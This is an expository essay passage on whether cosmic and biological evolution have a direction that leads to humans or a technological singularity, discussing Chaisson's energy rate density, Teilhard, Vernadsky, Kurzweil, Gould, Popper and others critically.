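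Rainey's criterion is stricter. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that he is asking how anyone could recognise a transition, not predicting one. To meet his criterion, human–AI combinations would have to differ, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection acted on the combination. Researchers could look for this in families by following children who had received copies of their parents' AI systems. The pairs of child and AI would have to resemble the parental pairs more than other pairs, and the inherited AI would have to affect how many descendants a family had. If giving children an unrelated family's system made no difference to either result, the AI would be part of their surroundings rather than their inheritance.

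Today's AI industry makes such inheritance difficult. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, but companies replace their models every year or so and usually send the same update to all customers. Each update removes differences between families, just as copying the average axe removes differences between axes. Parents could pass on little more than stored conversations, settings and habits of use.

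Companies might go through a transition sooner than families because they can reproduce faster. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes a business that stores its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system. Copies of the system could start new businesses and recruit their own staff. Schönfeldt examines the same possibility in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. Franchises already copy a successful business, but the head office normally opens new branches, and the branches do not found their own. To show that such a transition had happened, an observer would have to find businesses descended from other businesses over several generations, with inherited differences in their AI systems that made some lines multiply faster than others.

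The last sign would be a loss of independence like that of the mitochondrion. People in such a lineage could not have children or start a new business without their AI partner, and the AI system could not spread without them. Selection would also have produced traits that helped the combination but harmed one of its parts. No human–AI combination is known to meet these conditions.

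## Where cosmic evolution places human beings

Lewontin's conditions apply to organisms and to some technologies, but not to stars, because a star has no offspring that resemble it more than they resemble other stars. A single evolutionary history from the big bang to the present therefore requires a looser idea of evolution. Writers who have attempted such a history disagree widely about the place of human beings in it.

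### One history for stars, cells and cities

In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, Chaisson (2014) uses "evolution" for any change in how systems form, grow and develop. Physical evolution produced galaxies, stars and planets, biological evolution produced living things, and cultural evolution produced societies and machines. In his account, each new kind of system formed once conditions had changed enough to allow it. Living cells, for example, could form only after stars had made carbon and oxygen. He does not mean that one kind of system turned into the next, as if galaxies had become stars.

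Stars, cells and cities all depend on a flow of energy. According to the second law of thermodynamics, disorder in an isolated system does not decrease, but order can grow in one place if disorder grows at least as much around it. An animal stays ordered by taking in food and giving off heat, and a city by taking in fuel and food and giving off heat and waste. Without energy, the animal dies and the city falls apart, and a star that stops producing energy collapses.

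Chaisson also applies selection to everything. In his account, systems that can handle the energy flowing through them last and the others disappear, a process he prefers to call "non-random elimination". Stars are selected only in the way a sieve selects pebbles. The process explains which objects remain, but without inheritance it cannot accumulate improvements over generations. Chaisson accepts that selection is weaker among physical systems than among living ones.

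### Energy rate density

To compare such different systems, Chaisson uses energy rate density, which is the energy passing through a system each second divided by the system's mass:

energy rate density = power / mass

An adult human brain runs on about 20 watts and has a mass of about 1.35 kilograms, so its energy rate density is about 15 watts per kilogram. The Sun produces about 4 × 10^26 watts, but its mass is 2 × 10^30 kilograms, so its energy rate density is only 0.0002 watts per kilogram. Per kilogram, the brain uses about 75,000 times as much power as the Sun produces. The table gives Chaisson's values, converted from ergs per second per gram.

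| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way, including dark matter | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | 0.1 to 1 |
| Animals | 0.3 to 10 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Hunter-gatherer society | 4 |
| World society today | 50 |
| United States | 200 |
| Modern jet fighter | 8,200 |

Systems that appeared later generally have higher values. On Chaisson's graph of cosmic history, the curve is steeper for biological evolution than for physical evolution, and steepest for cultural evolution. He takes this as evidence that complexity has grown at an accelerating rate.

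Chaisson's figures for machines are rising faster than his figures for societies, and some machines already have higher figures than the human brain. He still considers the coming singularity one milestone among many, and thinks it is unlikely to be "the pinnacle or culmination" of cosmic evolution. He notes that new kinds of system have often coexisted with older ones, as animals do with plants, and suggests that people and machines might do the same.

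### Whether it measures complexity or power use

Measured by energy rate density, a jet fighter is about 4,000 times as complex as its pilot. In a comment printed with Chaisson's chapter, Modis calls this measure the best attempt he has seen to quantify complexity rigorously, but he doubts that anyone will accept results like this one. The comparison is also uneven, because Chaisson rates aircraft by the full power of their engines and the human body by its average daily food intake.

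*Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric* (Solis, 2023) collects further examples from Chaisson's 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution*. A Pentium II computer chip scores about 10 million watts per kilogram, nearly 700,000 times as much as a brain. The soil bacterium *Azotobacter* can reach 1,000, while the average plant scores only 0.09.

In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), Chaisson says he has "no qualms" about some cultural inventions scoring higher than human bodies and brains. He argues that people build machines that nature would probably never have produced without them, so those machines may well work in more complex ways than their makers. He expects exceptions like the bacteria in any survey this broad and considers the overall trend more important.

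Chaisson's distinction between complexity and intelligence answers the charge that he overrates machines, but it does not settle what he means by complexity. In *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (2015), he describes it as intricacy and variety among a system's interacting parts. In practice, he measures it either by the information needed to describe the system or by its energy flow per unit of mass. By the second measure, a chip that uses a lot of power for its mass is complex by definition. Solis objects that this makes the argument circular and that Chaisson should have checked his measure against others. Counting parts and connections instead would rank the chip below a brain, since a Pentium II has 7.5 million transistors and a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its nerve cells.

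Computers provide a good test because their complexity has increased. Chaisson's own figures for energy rate density are 6.4 watts per kilogram for ENIAC in the 1940s, 32 for the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s and 28 for a MacBook laptop around 2010. The value has risen only about fourfold since ENIAC and has fallen slightly since the Cray-1. Over the same period, engineers went from wiring thousands of vacuum tubes to putting hundreds of millions of transistors on a chip. Chaisson suggests that rising energy rate density may underlie Moore's law, but these figures do not support that. Engineers fitted more transistors into a computer largely by making each one use less power. Wasteful systems also score higher on this measure, because Chaisson counts all the energy a system uses, including the part it loses as heat.

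The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. For world society, Chaisson divides all the energy people use by the mass of their bodies alone. He leaves out buildings, roads and vehicles, as he would leave out clothes when weighing a person. Unlike clothes, however, cars and factories use much of the energy in his total. Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated in 2020 that everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Including that mass lowers the figure for world society from 50 watts per kilogram to about 0.02, below that of the average plant.

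Energy rate density therefore measures how intensively a system uses power. It often rises with complexity across systems as different as a star, a plant and an animal, and Solis expects it to agree with most of the major steps in cosmic history. It is an unreliable guide to complexity among more similar systems, and it does not show that machines have overtaken people in anything except power per kilogram. It also cannot settle whether a singularity would be one milestone among many. If greater-than-human intelligence were unlike earlier milestones, it would be because of what that intelligence could do, which power per kilogram does not measure.

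### Teilhard's and Vernadsky's noospheres

Teilhard de Chardin had no such measure, and he saw a destination where Chaisson sees none. He set out his theory in *The Phenomenon of Man*, which appeared in 1955, after his death, because his religious superiors had not let him publish it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. All matter has an inner side, which is a faint form of consciousness.
2. The more complex the arrangement of matter, the more intense its consciousness.
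3. In human beings, consciousness becomes able to reflect on itself, so that people not only know things but know that they know them.
4. As people multiply on a round planet, they cannot spread out forever, so their minds become more and more closely linked. Together they form the noosphere.
5. The noosphere converges on the Omega Point, where individuals join without losing their personalities. Omega already exists and draws evolution towards itself, and Teilhard identified it with Christ.

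Teilhard saw man as "the arrow pointing the way" to the world's final unification, which he thought more wonderful than being the static centre of the universe, a position he denied man held. His argument depends heavily on its first step, for which he had no independent evidence. The biologist Peter Medawar attacked the whole book in a famous review.

Vernadsky also used the word "noosphere", for something that a chemist could measure. He regarded living things as a geological force because they move enormous quantities of matter through the air, water and soil. In an essay published in English in 1945, he described the noosphere as a new state of the biosphere, in which human thought and work reshape it on a planetary scale. His examples included metallic aluminium, which hardly occurs in nature but which factories were producing in large amounts. He also asked how thought can change material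 processes when it is not a form of energy. He left this question unanswered, and Chaisson's measure avoids it.

Vernadsky saw humans as powerful but still part of the biosphere that feeds them. For him, the noosphere is a change that people make to a planet, and he did not need Teilhard de Chardin's Omega Point to explain it. His theory is easier to accept than Teilhard's because anyone can check whether human activity has changed the chemistry of the Earth's surface.

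### From the big bang to machine minds

The historian David Christian began teaching Big History, a course that starts with the big bang, in Sydney in 1989. He organises it around eight thresholds at which something more complex appeared:

1. the big bang
2. the first stars
3. new chemical elements
4. the Earth and the solar system
5. life
6. human beings
7. farming
8. the modern revolution

In his account, "collective learning" distinguishes people from other animals. People share so much information through language that each generation can add to what earlier ones knew.

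Human beings have existed for only about 0.002% of cosmic history, but three of the eight thresholds are about them. Chaisson complains that big historians tell a "provincial" story about one galaxy, one star, one planet and one species. The complaint is fair, but Christian is writing for human readers, who have good reason to focus on their own past. A local history of Sydney does not imply that Sydney is the most important city in the world. Chaisson's main graph is also local, because it includes only systems on the path that led to humans. If early bacteria used energy as quickly as *Azotobacter* can, adding them to the graph would put a point above the one for the human brain, billions of years before brains existed.

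Kurzweil tells the story in terms of information instead of energy. He divides it into six epochs, most of which he defines by where information is stored:

1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms and molecules
2. Biology, with information in DNA
3. Brains, with information in patterns of nerve cells
4. Technology, with information in the designs of hardware and software
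5. The merger of technology with human intelligence
6. The universe "wakes up", as intelligence spreads through its matter and energy

In Kurzweil's scheme, the singularity begins the fifth epoch. In the sixth, intelligent beings rearrange ordinary matter so that it can compute, and eventually saturate the universe with intelligence. The first four epochs summarise the past, and his milestone chart is meant to show how they speed up. Nobody has observed anything like the sixth.

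James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that life helps to keep the Earth habitable, expected machines to take over much sooner, and on Earth. He named his book *Novacene* (2019) after the coming age of electronic life, and called its inhabitants "cyborgs", even though they would contain no flesh. He believed they might think 10,000 times as fast as people and see us much as we see plants. He was hopeful about the result because an overheated Earth would be dangerous for cyborgs too, so they would need living things to help keep it cool. That would give them a reason to preserve forests and plankton, but not much reason to preserve people in particular.

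The futurist John Smart, writing for the Centauri Dreams website, compares the universe to a growing organism. Identical twins have different fingerprints, but both go through childhood, puberty and old age. Smart calls the unpredictable, varied part of such a process evolution and the predictable part development. He believes that the universe has both, and that life beyond biology is a stage of development on every Earth-like planet. Advanced civilisations would then move into ever smaller and denser systems instead of colonising space. They would end up in something like a black hole, where they might be able to meet one another.

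On this view, humanity contributes its own knowledge and experience, but the general outcome does not depend on that contribution. Smart admits that little science can confirm or refute his beliefs about advanced intelligence. A reader objected that adults are more predictable than children partly because of their culture, and Smart replied that ageing makes people predictable in every culture. The larger problem is that biologists recognise development by comparing many embryos, but Smart can observe only one universe and one technological civilisation.

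Last (2015), in *Big Historical Foundations for Deep Future Speculations*, calls the possible birth of technological life "atechnogenesis", by analogy with abiogenesis, the origin of life from chemistry. He describes two possible forms of an "Omega Civilization", expansion and compression, which roughly match Kurzweil's outward path and Smart's inward one.

In later work, Last gives a dialectical reading of this history, in which change comes from the tension between the world as it is and the world that people want. He argues that a purely physical history of the universe leaves out the people writing it. Their ideals affect what happens next even when nothing in the world corresponds to them yet. Belief in heaven shaped civilisations, and Kurzweil's hope of escaping death has influenced people who build AI. Last sees the singularity as a technological version of the transformation that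 Judaism, Christianity and Islam promise.

This part of his reading is plausible and explains why forecasting the singularity is not like forecasting an eclipse. He also conjectures that physical laws produce observers who may eventually produce physical laws. This conjecture does not follow from the influence of ideals on history, and there is no evidence for it.

### Whether humans are displaced or restored

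The table compares the eight accounts on the purpose of cosmic evolution and its final product, two marks of a human-centred cosmology. It also lists any special role people still have.

| Account | Purpose of the process | Are people the final product? | Special role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaisson | None | No | Beginning to control matter and evolution |
| Teilhard | Union in the Omega Point | Yes, in a transformed state | Carrying evolution towards Omega |
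| Vernadsky | None needed | Left open | Reshaping the planet through thought and work |
| Christian | None | No | Learning collectively |
| Kurzweil | Greater order and intelligence | Only if merged beings count as people | Starting technological evolution |
| Lovelock | Perhaps a universe that understands itself | No | Being the first to understand the cosmos |
| Smart | Perhaps the universe's own reproduction | No | Contributing local knowledge and experience |
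| Last | Not fixed in advance | Left open | Shaping the outcome through their ideals |

None of these writers treats present-day humans as the final product of evolution, so all of them give up part of the older view of humanity's place. Several, however, give people a new distinction that is almost as grand. At the end of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argues that people are central, in reply to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that great scientific revolutions knock humans off their pedestals. His reason is that human brains can model the world and human hands can change it, and together these started the evolution of technology.

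Chaisson does give humans some special importance. In *Future Evolution* (2013), he writes that the dawn of a "Life Era" makes the present generation part of "an astronomically significant transformation". He counts it as only the second such change in cosmic history, after matter came to dominate radiation. This is a much grander status than being one singularity among many, although he would extend it to any other technological species.

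Chaisson's evidence is a graph on which energy rate density rises above the energy densities of radiation and matter. The quantities have different units, so the points where the curves cross have no physical meaning. Converting the graph from grams and centimetres to kilograms and metres would shift the curves a thousandfold relative to each other and change the dates at which they cross. Chaisson describes the comparison as "only aesthetic".

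The most attractive account of what newly distinguishes human beings is that the universe becomes conscious through them. This is true in the modest sense that people are conscious and made of the same matter as everything else, so some of the universe's matter is conscious. It does not follow that the universe as a whole is conscious, since a whole can lack the properties of its parts, or that it had been trying to become conscious. Other animals are probably conscious too, so a claim that singles out people has to be about understanding the cosmos rather than about consciousness in general.

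Even then, the distinction depends on whether anyone else understands the cosmos. Lovelock thought that people were alone, since intelligent life took a large part of the universe's age to evolve on Earth. Kurzweil also thinks so, because an older civilisation should by now have spread far enough for astronomers to notice it. Smart says astronomers have not noticed advanced civilisations because those civilisations turn inwards, and Chaisson thinks other technological species probably exist. The extinction of humanity and its machines would leave nobody to understand the universe if Lovelock and Kurzweil are right, but would remove only one such species among several, perhaps many, if Smart or Chaisson is right. Finding another such species would decide between these views, but astronomers have not found one.

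### Scheler's reply

Humanity's place can also be defended without claiming that people are alone or the goal of anything. In *What Is the Human Being, and What Is Our Place*, O’Brien (2022) draws such a defence from the German philosopher Max Scheler to answer transhumanism, the programme of using technology to overcome human biological limits. In *The Human Place in the Cosmos* (1928), Scheler accepted that people share a great deal with other living things. Plants have a basic urge to live and grow, and animals add instinct, learned habits and, in some cases, practical intelligence. He knew of experiments in which chimpanzees solved problems with sticks and boxes. He thought that a clever chimpanzee and Thomas Edison, considered only as an inventor, differed greatly in degree but not in kind.

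According to Scheler, people differ from animals in having *Geist*, a word usually translated as "spirit" or "mind". People can set aside the drives that make an animal respond to things as food, danger or a possible mate, and ask what a thing is, apart from its use. Scheler's example was the Buddha, who grasped the nature of suffering in general from seeing one poor man, one sick man and one dead man. People can also refuse to act on their impulses.

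On Scheler's view, even if a singularity produced a machine that surpassed every engineer, the machine would not have surpassed people in what makes them human, because inventing better machines is practical intelligence. Energy rate density would not capture this difference, because Scheler thought that *Geist* has no energy of its own and works by redirecting the energy of the drives. O'Brien adds that people shape themselves according to their image of what they are. A society that regards people as a design to improve may therefore start to treat them as one.

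Gradual change can produce differences in kind, although Chaisson holds that complex systems differ only in degree. A child learns to speak gradually, with no identifiable day on which it happens, yet a ten-year-old can tell a story and a newborn cannot. Evolution could have produced *Geist* in the same way. Chimpanzees can pass up a smaller piece of food to wait for a larger one, which looks like an early form of self-denial. Scheler could answer that the chimpanzee is still serving its appetite in a cleverer way.

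However, this reply bases the distinction on a capacity, which humans would share with any other animal or machine that could step back from its own aims and ask what things are. It would be hard to tell whether a machine had this capacity, because the machine might discuss suffering fluently without having any drives to set aside.

O'Brien explains that Scheler regarded *Geist* as a basic aspect of ultimate reality that underlies individual minds. Scheler also believed that this reality reaches fulfilment through human beings, which gives them a cosmic role almost as large as the one Teilhard gave them. The evidence about animals and people supports, at most, Scheler's narrower claim that people have a distinctive ability.

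## Whether evolution has a direction or a goal

Teilhard and Kurzweil both treated the growth of complexity as evidence of where the universe is heading. Nearly all biologists accept that the most complex organisms today are far more complex than anything alive three billion years ago, but they disagree about what caused the increase. Any forecast that the increase will continue depends on what caused it.

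A trend towards complexity is driven if something, such as natural selection, makes increases more likely than decreases in most lineages. It is passive if increases and decreases are equally likely, but a minimum level of complexity means that lineages near it can spread only towards greater complexity. A process with a goal does something that neither kind of trend requires, which is to correct for disturbances on the way to its end state, as embryos do. When the biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo in 1891, each could grow into a small but complete larva.

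### Gould's random walk

Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life's trend towards complexity is passive. He compared it to a drunkard who staggers at random along a pavement, with the wall of a bar on one side and the gutter on the other. The drunkard cannot walk through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter without aiming for it. The wall represents the minimum complexity an organism needs to live. The first organisms started next to it, so their descendants could become much more complex but hardly any simpler. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* quotes his conclusion that the increase is "a passive consequence of growth in a system with no directional bias".

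To illustrate with a small model, suppose that 1,000 lineages start at level 0. At each step, every lineage has an equal chance of moving up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 0 stays there instead of moving down. The table gives the expected results.

| Steps | Lineages at level 0 | Level of the middle lineage | Level of the most complex lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 6 | about 33 |
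| 400 | 40 | 13 | about 67 |
| 1,600 | 20 | 26 | about 135 |

Nothing in this process favours complexity, but the maximum and average complexity both rise, while level 0 remains the most common level. The rise slows because the number of steps has to quadruple for the maximum to double. A passive trend this simple therefore does not support a law of accelerating returns. Complexity would rise faster if lineages multiplied, or if complex lineages took bigger steps.

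The model does not reproduce a fact that Gould stressed, that most organisms are still bacteria. In the table, the share of lineages at level 0 falls from 8% to 2%. To match Gould's fact, most simple lineages would have to stay simple, presumably because bacteria already do well without becoming more complex. Selection would then matter a great deal, but it would work against complexity in those lineages.

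### Tests for a drive

Biologists have three standard tests for telling a driven trend in complexity from a passive one. The first is to check whether the minimum complexity rises over time, as it probably would if the trend were driven. The second is to compare ancestors with their descendants and count the increases and decreases in complexity. The third is to look at groups that started far above the lower limit on complexity, where a passive trend should produce about as many simpler descendants as more complex ones.

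The palaeontologist John Alroy compared related species of North American fossil mammals in 1998 and found that new species were on average about 9% heavier than older species of the same genus. *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity*, a critical review from the Institute for the Study of Complex Systems, reports that Gould had dismissed Cope's rule, the tendency of lineages to grow larger, as an artefact of life having started small. Alroy's result suggests a real drive towards larger size in these mammals, though a larger animal is not necessarily more complex.

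Studies of complexity itself have produced mixed results. In *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria*, researchers applied all three tests to 91 genomes of cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, and concluded that the trend was driven. Most of their measures had a long tail towards high complexity, but they note that a passive trend would produce one too, so they needed the other evidence.

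*Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* rejects both a random walk and a single long drive as explanations for the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives. A model with several preferred levels of complexity fitted better, in which lineages hover around one level until conditions shift them to another. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) reports that selection in simulated evolution favoured greater complexity under some conditions and stable complexity under others. It concludes that at the scale of species the evolution of complexity may be entirely driven, "just not in a single direction".

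Results for one kind of complexity are also weak evidence about another. Biologists can count genes, cell types or organs, and *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* notes that a change at one of these levels is often a poor predictor of change at the others. A drive towards more complicated backbones would therefore not imply a drive towards larger brains.

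Some early believers in a singularity knew Gould's argument. The writer Damien Broderick summarised it for the Extropians' mailing list in *Stephen Jay Gould and Progress* (1997). A reply the next day, *Re* (1997), objected that brain sizes had increased markedly over time. This is a fair point about some animals, since cleverer predators can favour cleverer prey, and vice versa. Such an arms race would be a driven trend within one group, and could occur even if life as a whole followed Gould's random walk. The important question for the singularity thesis is whether such arms races usually lead to technology.

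### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to an early point and letting it run again. He thought that small accidents would make it turn out differently each time, and that human-like intelligence would probably not reappear. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris disagreed in *Life's Solution* (2003). He collected cases of convergence, in which unrelated lineages evolved the same feature independently, and argued that only a limited number of solutions work, so they evolve repeatedly. He expected intelligence to be one of them.

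Biologists can replay evolution on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same strain and kept them in identical conditions. All twelve came to grow faster and have larger cells, the kind of predictable result Conway Morris would expect. But after about 31,500 generations, only one population had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in its broth, in the presence of oxygen. When Lenski's group restarted this population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. An earlier, unpredictable mutation seems to have made it possible, as Gould would expect.

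Eyes are the best-known case of convergence. By one estimate, they evolved independently at least 40 times, although many of these lineages inherited some of the same genes for detecting light and building eyes. People could be here to study eyes even if only one lineage had evolved them, so the other origins are good evidence that eyes evolve easily.

Complex cells, the kind that make up all animals and plants, have only one known origin. People could not exist on a planet where this step had never happened, so its occurrence on Earth is very weak evidence of how likely it was. The lack of a second origin is more informative. If a planet like Earth produced three further origins on average, the chance of finding none would be about 5%. But later complex cells might have evolved and died out, or the first ones might have already filled the available niches. The evidence is compatible with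 complex cells being extremely rare in the universe but does not prove that they are.

Technological intelligence has features of both cases. Crows, apes, dolphins and octopuses solve difficult problems, and their last common ancestor was a much simpler animal, so some kinds of intelligence have evolved more than once. Only the human lineage developed technology that people improve over many generations. Humans may have prevented other lineages from doing the same, since they spread across the planet in roughly 100,000 years.

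The astronomer Charles Lineweaver answers that isolated continents were natural replays of evolution. Australia, South America, Madagascar and New Zealand each spent tens of millions of years apart from the places where humans evolved, and none produced a technological species before people arrived. This counts against any strong drive towards technology, but it does not show that technology is nearly impossible, because the replays began with animals already in place and lasted for only a small part of the time that animals have existed.

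Even without a drive, some steps must come in a certain order. The palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach described six broad stages, from the first cells to intelligence and technology, each of which depended on the one before. This explains why technology came late in the history of life, but it does not imply that life was bound to reach it.

### Direction without a designer

The journalist Robert Wright argued in *Nonzero* (2000) that evolution has a direction, and he based this on game theory instead of a cosmic plan. In a non-zero-sum game, the players can gain or lose together, whereas in a zero-sum game such as chess, one player gains only what the other loses. One of his examples of a non-zero-sum game is the rabbit hunt of the Shoshone of North America, who drove rabbits into nets too large for one family to manage. If each family could catch 10 rabbits alone and 15 by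 joining in, all would have a reason to cooperate.

According to Wright, groups that cooperate well tend to outcompete other groups or be imitated by them. Writing, money and printing allow more people to communicate and trust one another, which creates further opportunities to cooperate. He saw the same pattern when genes came to share a cell and cells came to share a body. The result is a direction towards larger and more complicated forms of cooperation, even though individual empires collapse.

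Wright's argument is stronger than a list of milestones because it includes a mechanism that could produce the trend. But inventions that help people cooperate also help rulers control them, and a nuclear war is a non-zero-sum game that everyone loses. The argument also predicts wider cooperation, not greater intelligence, so a world government with no AI would fit it as well as a singularity would. Wright also suggested that such a directional process might have a purpose, but his case for the direction does not depend on this.

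*Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* also describes evolution as having a direction but no goal. In that account, societies and living things become more ordered to survive when their conditions grow less stable, and the increase in order is a side effect of these many attempts.

Selection among universes could in principle produce something that looks like a cosmic purpose. The physicist Lee Smolin proposed that black holes create new universes whose physical constants differ slightly from their parents'. Universes that make more black holes would have more offspring. In *Does Cosmological Evolution Select for Technology?* (2019), Jeffrey Shainline suggests that technological civilisations could make far more black holes than stars do. He estimates that about a billion stars have collapsed in the Milky Way, whereas a civilisation could turn one ordinary asteroid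 into a trillion tiny black holes. Selection might therefore have favoured constants that permit stars, life and technology together.

Shainline proposes to test this with computer simulations that vary the physical constants and check, for example, how often the conditions for life coincide with those for useful superconductors. If they rarely coincide, it would be surprising that our universe has both. However, nobody has seen a black hole produce a universe, and a surprising coincidence might have another explanation. Even if Shainline is right, technology would have a purpose only in the sense that wings are for flying, and it would serve the reproduction of universes rather than the interests of people.

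### Medawar's review and Kurzweil's language of purpose

Peter Medawar's 1961 review, *The Phenomenon of Man*, has the same title as the book it reviews, in which Teilhard described evolution's ascent towards the Omega Point. The review is famously scornful, but it also makes several precise objections. Medawar complains that Teilhard uses words such as "energy", "force" and "dimension" as metaphors but expects them to have the authority they have in physics. Teilhard treats consciousness, for instance, sometimes as a form of energy, sometimes as a dimension and sometimes as a kind of particle.

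Medawar also objects to how Teilhard identifies a direction in evolution. Teilhard claims that evolution leads to bigger and better brains, but he sets plants aside because they have no nervous systems, and he has difficulty fitting insects into the claim. Medawar summarises the claim as holding in every line of descent "except only in those in which it does not occur". He adds that complexity cannot grow "in geometrical progression", as Teilhard says it does, because no single scale measures it. He does not deny that evolution often increases order, and even suggests that genetic material might tend to produce variants more complex than an organism needs. Such a tendency would be a drive, but Medawar denies that it would have anything to do with consciousness.

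Several of these criticisms also apply to Kurzweil. His epochs follow the path that led to human technology and leave out the far more numerous lineages that did not. He describes exponential growth in the complexity of intelligence since the big bang, but has no common scale for comparing a molecule, a brain and a computer. He defines order as information that fits a purpose, and calls the growth of order the purpose of the universe. That definition already assumes a purpose, so it cannot help show that the universe has one. His claim of "destiny" is also unsupported, because the trends on his graphs are not guaranteed to continue.

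Other criticisms of Teilhard do not apply to Kurzweil. Kurzweil's argument does not require every particle to have a rudimentary mind, as Teilhard's does, and his graph of computing speed per dollar measures something definite. Medawar also rejected the idea, which Kurzweil accepts, that genetic and cultural evolution are two episodes of one continuous process. This objection is less decisive than the others, because some technologies meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution. But even if both processes involve selection, they need not follow a single law of acceleration.

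### Popper's argument against laws of history

Medawar attacked a goal in nature, while the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the idea that history follows laws. His main target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was Marxism, but his argument is general:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover in the future.
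3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

Popper supported the second step by pointing out that anyone who knew tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He also claimed to have proved that no scientist or machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a computer would have to finish tomorrow's calculation today to predict its result. A faster computer might do this, but nobody could predict the faster computer's own results. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

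Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people do not know yet, then nobody knows it now, but this does not prove that any important discoveries are still to come. The objection is logically correct, though it would be very strange if discoveries stopped. The article's more useful objection is that people might know some things about the future without knowing all the important developments. Early in the twentieth century, for example, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it.

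Trend forecasts make use of this gap. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He did not need to know which inventions would make this possible, just as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Popper's argument does not rule out such forecasts, and he recognised a limit of this kind himself. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post by naimisha_forest, quotes him as saying that he had refuted only the possibility of predicting developments to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them.

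Popper's argument applies strongly to a singularity, which would depend on new knowledge about as much as any event could. If he is right, no one can scientifically predict what superhuman machines will discover or what will follow from those discoveries. Vinge would agree, since he thought human models would fail after the singularity. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places the idea on the border between what Popper called technological prediction and what he condemned as prophecy, because a singularity would be both a product of human ingenuity and a sign of its limits.

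Popper's second argument is a stronger objection to trend forecasts. A law of nature holds wherever its conditions are met, but a trend describes one period of history and may end when the conditions behind it change. World population followed von Foerster's hyperbola while larger populations grew faster, and departed from it when birth rates fell. Moore's forecast held for much longer than he had predicted, but only because companies kept finding it worthwhile to spend more on research and factories.

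The universe also has only one history, which was the problem with Smart's comparison to a growing organism. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Popper remarks that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, would not let anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Astronomers can predict eclipses from a single solar system because it is isolated, stable and repetitive, but human history is none of these.

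A forecaster can meet this second argument by stating the conditions. "If computing keeps getting cheaper at this rate, a given amount of it will cost $1,000 in 2045" is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper accepted. Bostrom's forecast is also conditional, but Kurzweil's claim that the singularity is humanity's destiny is not.

### Snooks and the charge of historicism

In *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), Christian Perone applies Popper's term to predictions of a singularity. *Singularities* (2013) compares them with Marxist history, in which a dramatic revolution is also supposed to be scientifically inevitable. The economic historian Graeme Donald Snooks made this charge in the most detail, in a 2020 chapter on whether singularity is a scientific concept or "the metaphysical construct of historicism". Fisher and Severini report that Snooks thought the models were too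 simple to support the conclusions people drew from them.

Snooks also disputed the shape of the curve. Antony Harper (2020) explains in *Fresh Look at the Global History* that Snooks found an exponential trend in history where other contributors to the same book found a hyperbolic one. An exponential trend implies no particular date for a singularity. The results in the book's other chapters also differ. One model puts the singularity in the year 3930, about nineteen centuries after the dates Korotayev obtained from his hyperbolas. These inconsistent results are a reason to doubt that the models describe a genuine law of history.

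However, *Uncovering the Laws of Global History* (Snooks, 2000) offers a method for deriving laws of history, which Snooks contrasts with "the old historicist fallacy". Popper would probably have thought Snooks had replaced one form of historicism with another. The objection that a curve is not its own explanation still stands, but it applies to an exponential curve as much as to a hyperbolic one.

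Some singularity modellers avoid the charge of prophecy by making a weaker claim. Korotayev and LePoire write in *The Singularity in Big History* that a trend towards a singularity does not mean one will happen. They expect a slowdown instead, as Korotayev did in 2018. Their forecast is more cautious than Kurzweil's, but it still relies on a pattern in one history, and that pattern does not show what would happen after the predicted date. The forecast would be easier to test if they stated the economic or biological causes of a slowdown.

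### The comparison with religion

Many critics say the singularity is religion in technical language. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* calls it science fiction's "faith-based initiative". Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, worked out the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). In ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, believers feel trapped in a corrupt world and expect a perfect one to replace it, which they will enter in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil, who hoped people would escape the body's weaknesses by moving their minds into machines.

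In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray described Victorian researchers who looked for scientific evidence of an afterlife and Soviet thinkers who expected science to make people immortal, and he treated Kurzweil's hope of defeating death as a continuation of theirs. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn had lost her evangelical faith before she read Kurzweil, and she recognised in his work the resurrection and eternal life that she had stopped believing in. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), she also traced similarities between his ideas and Teilhard's, and a possible historical link between them.

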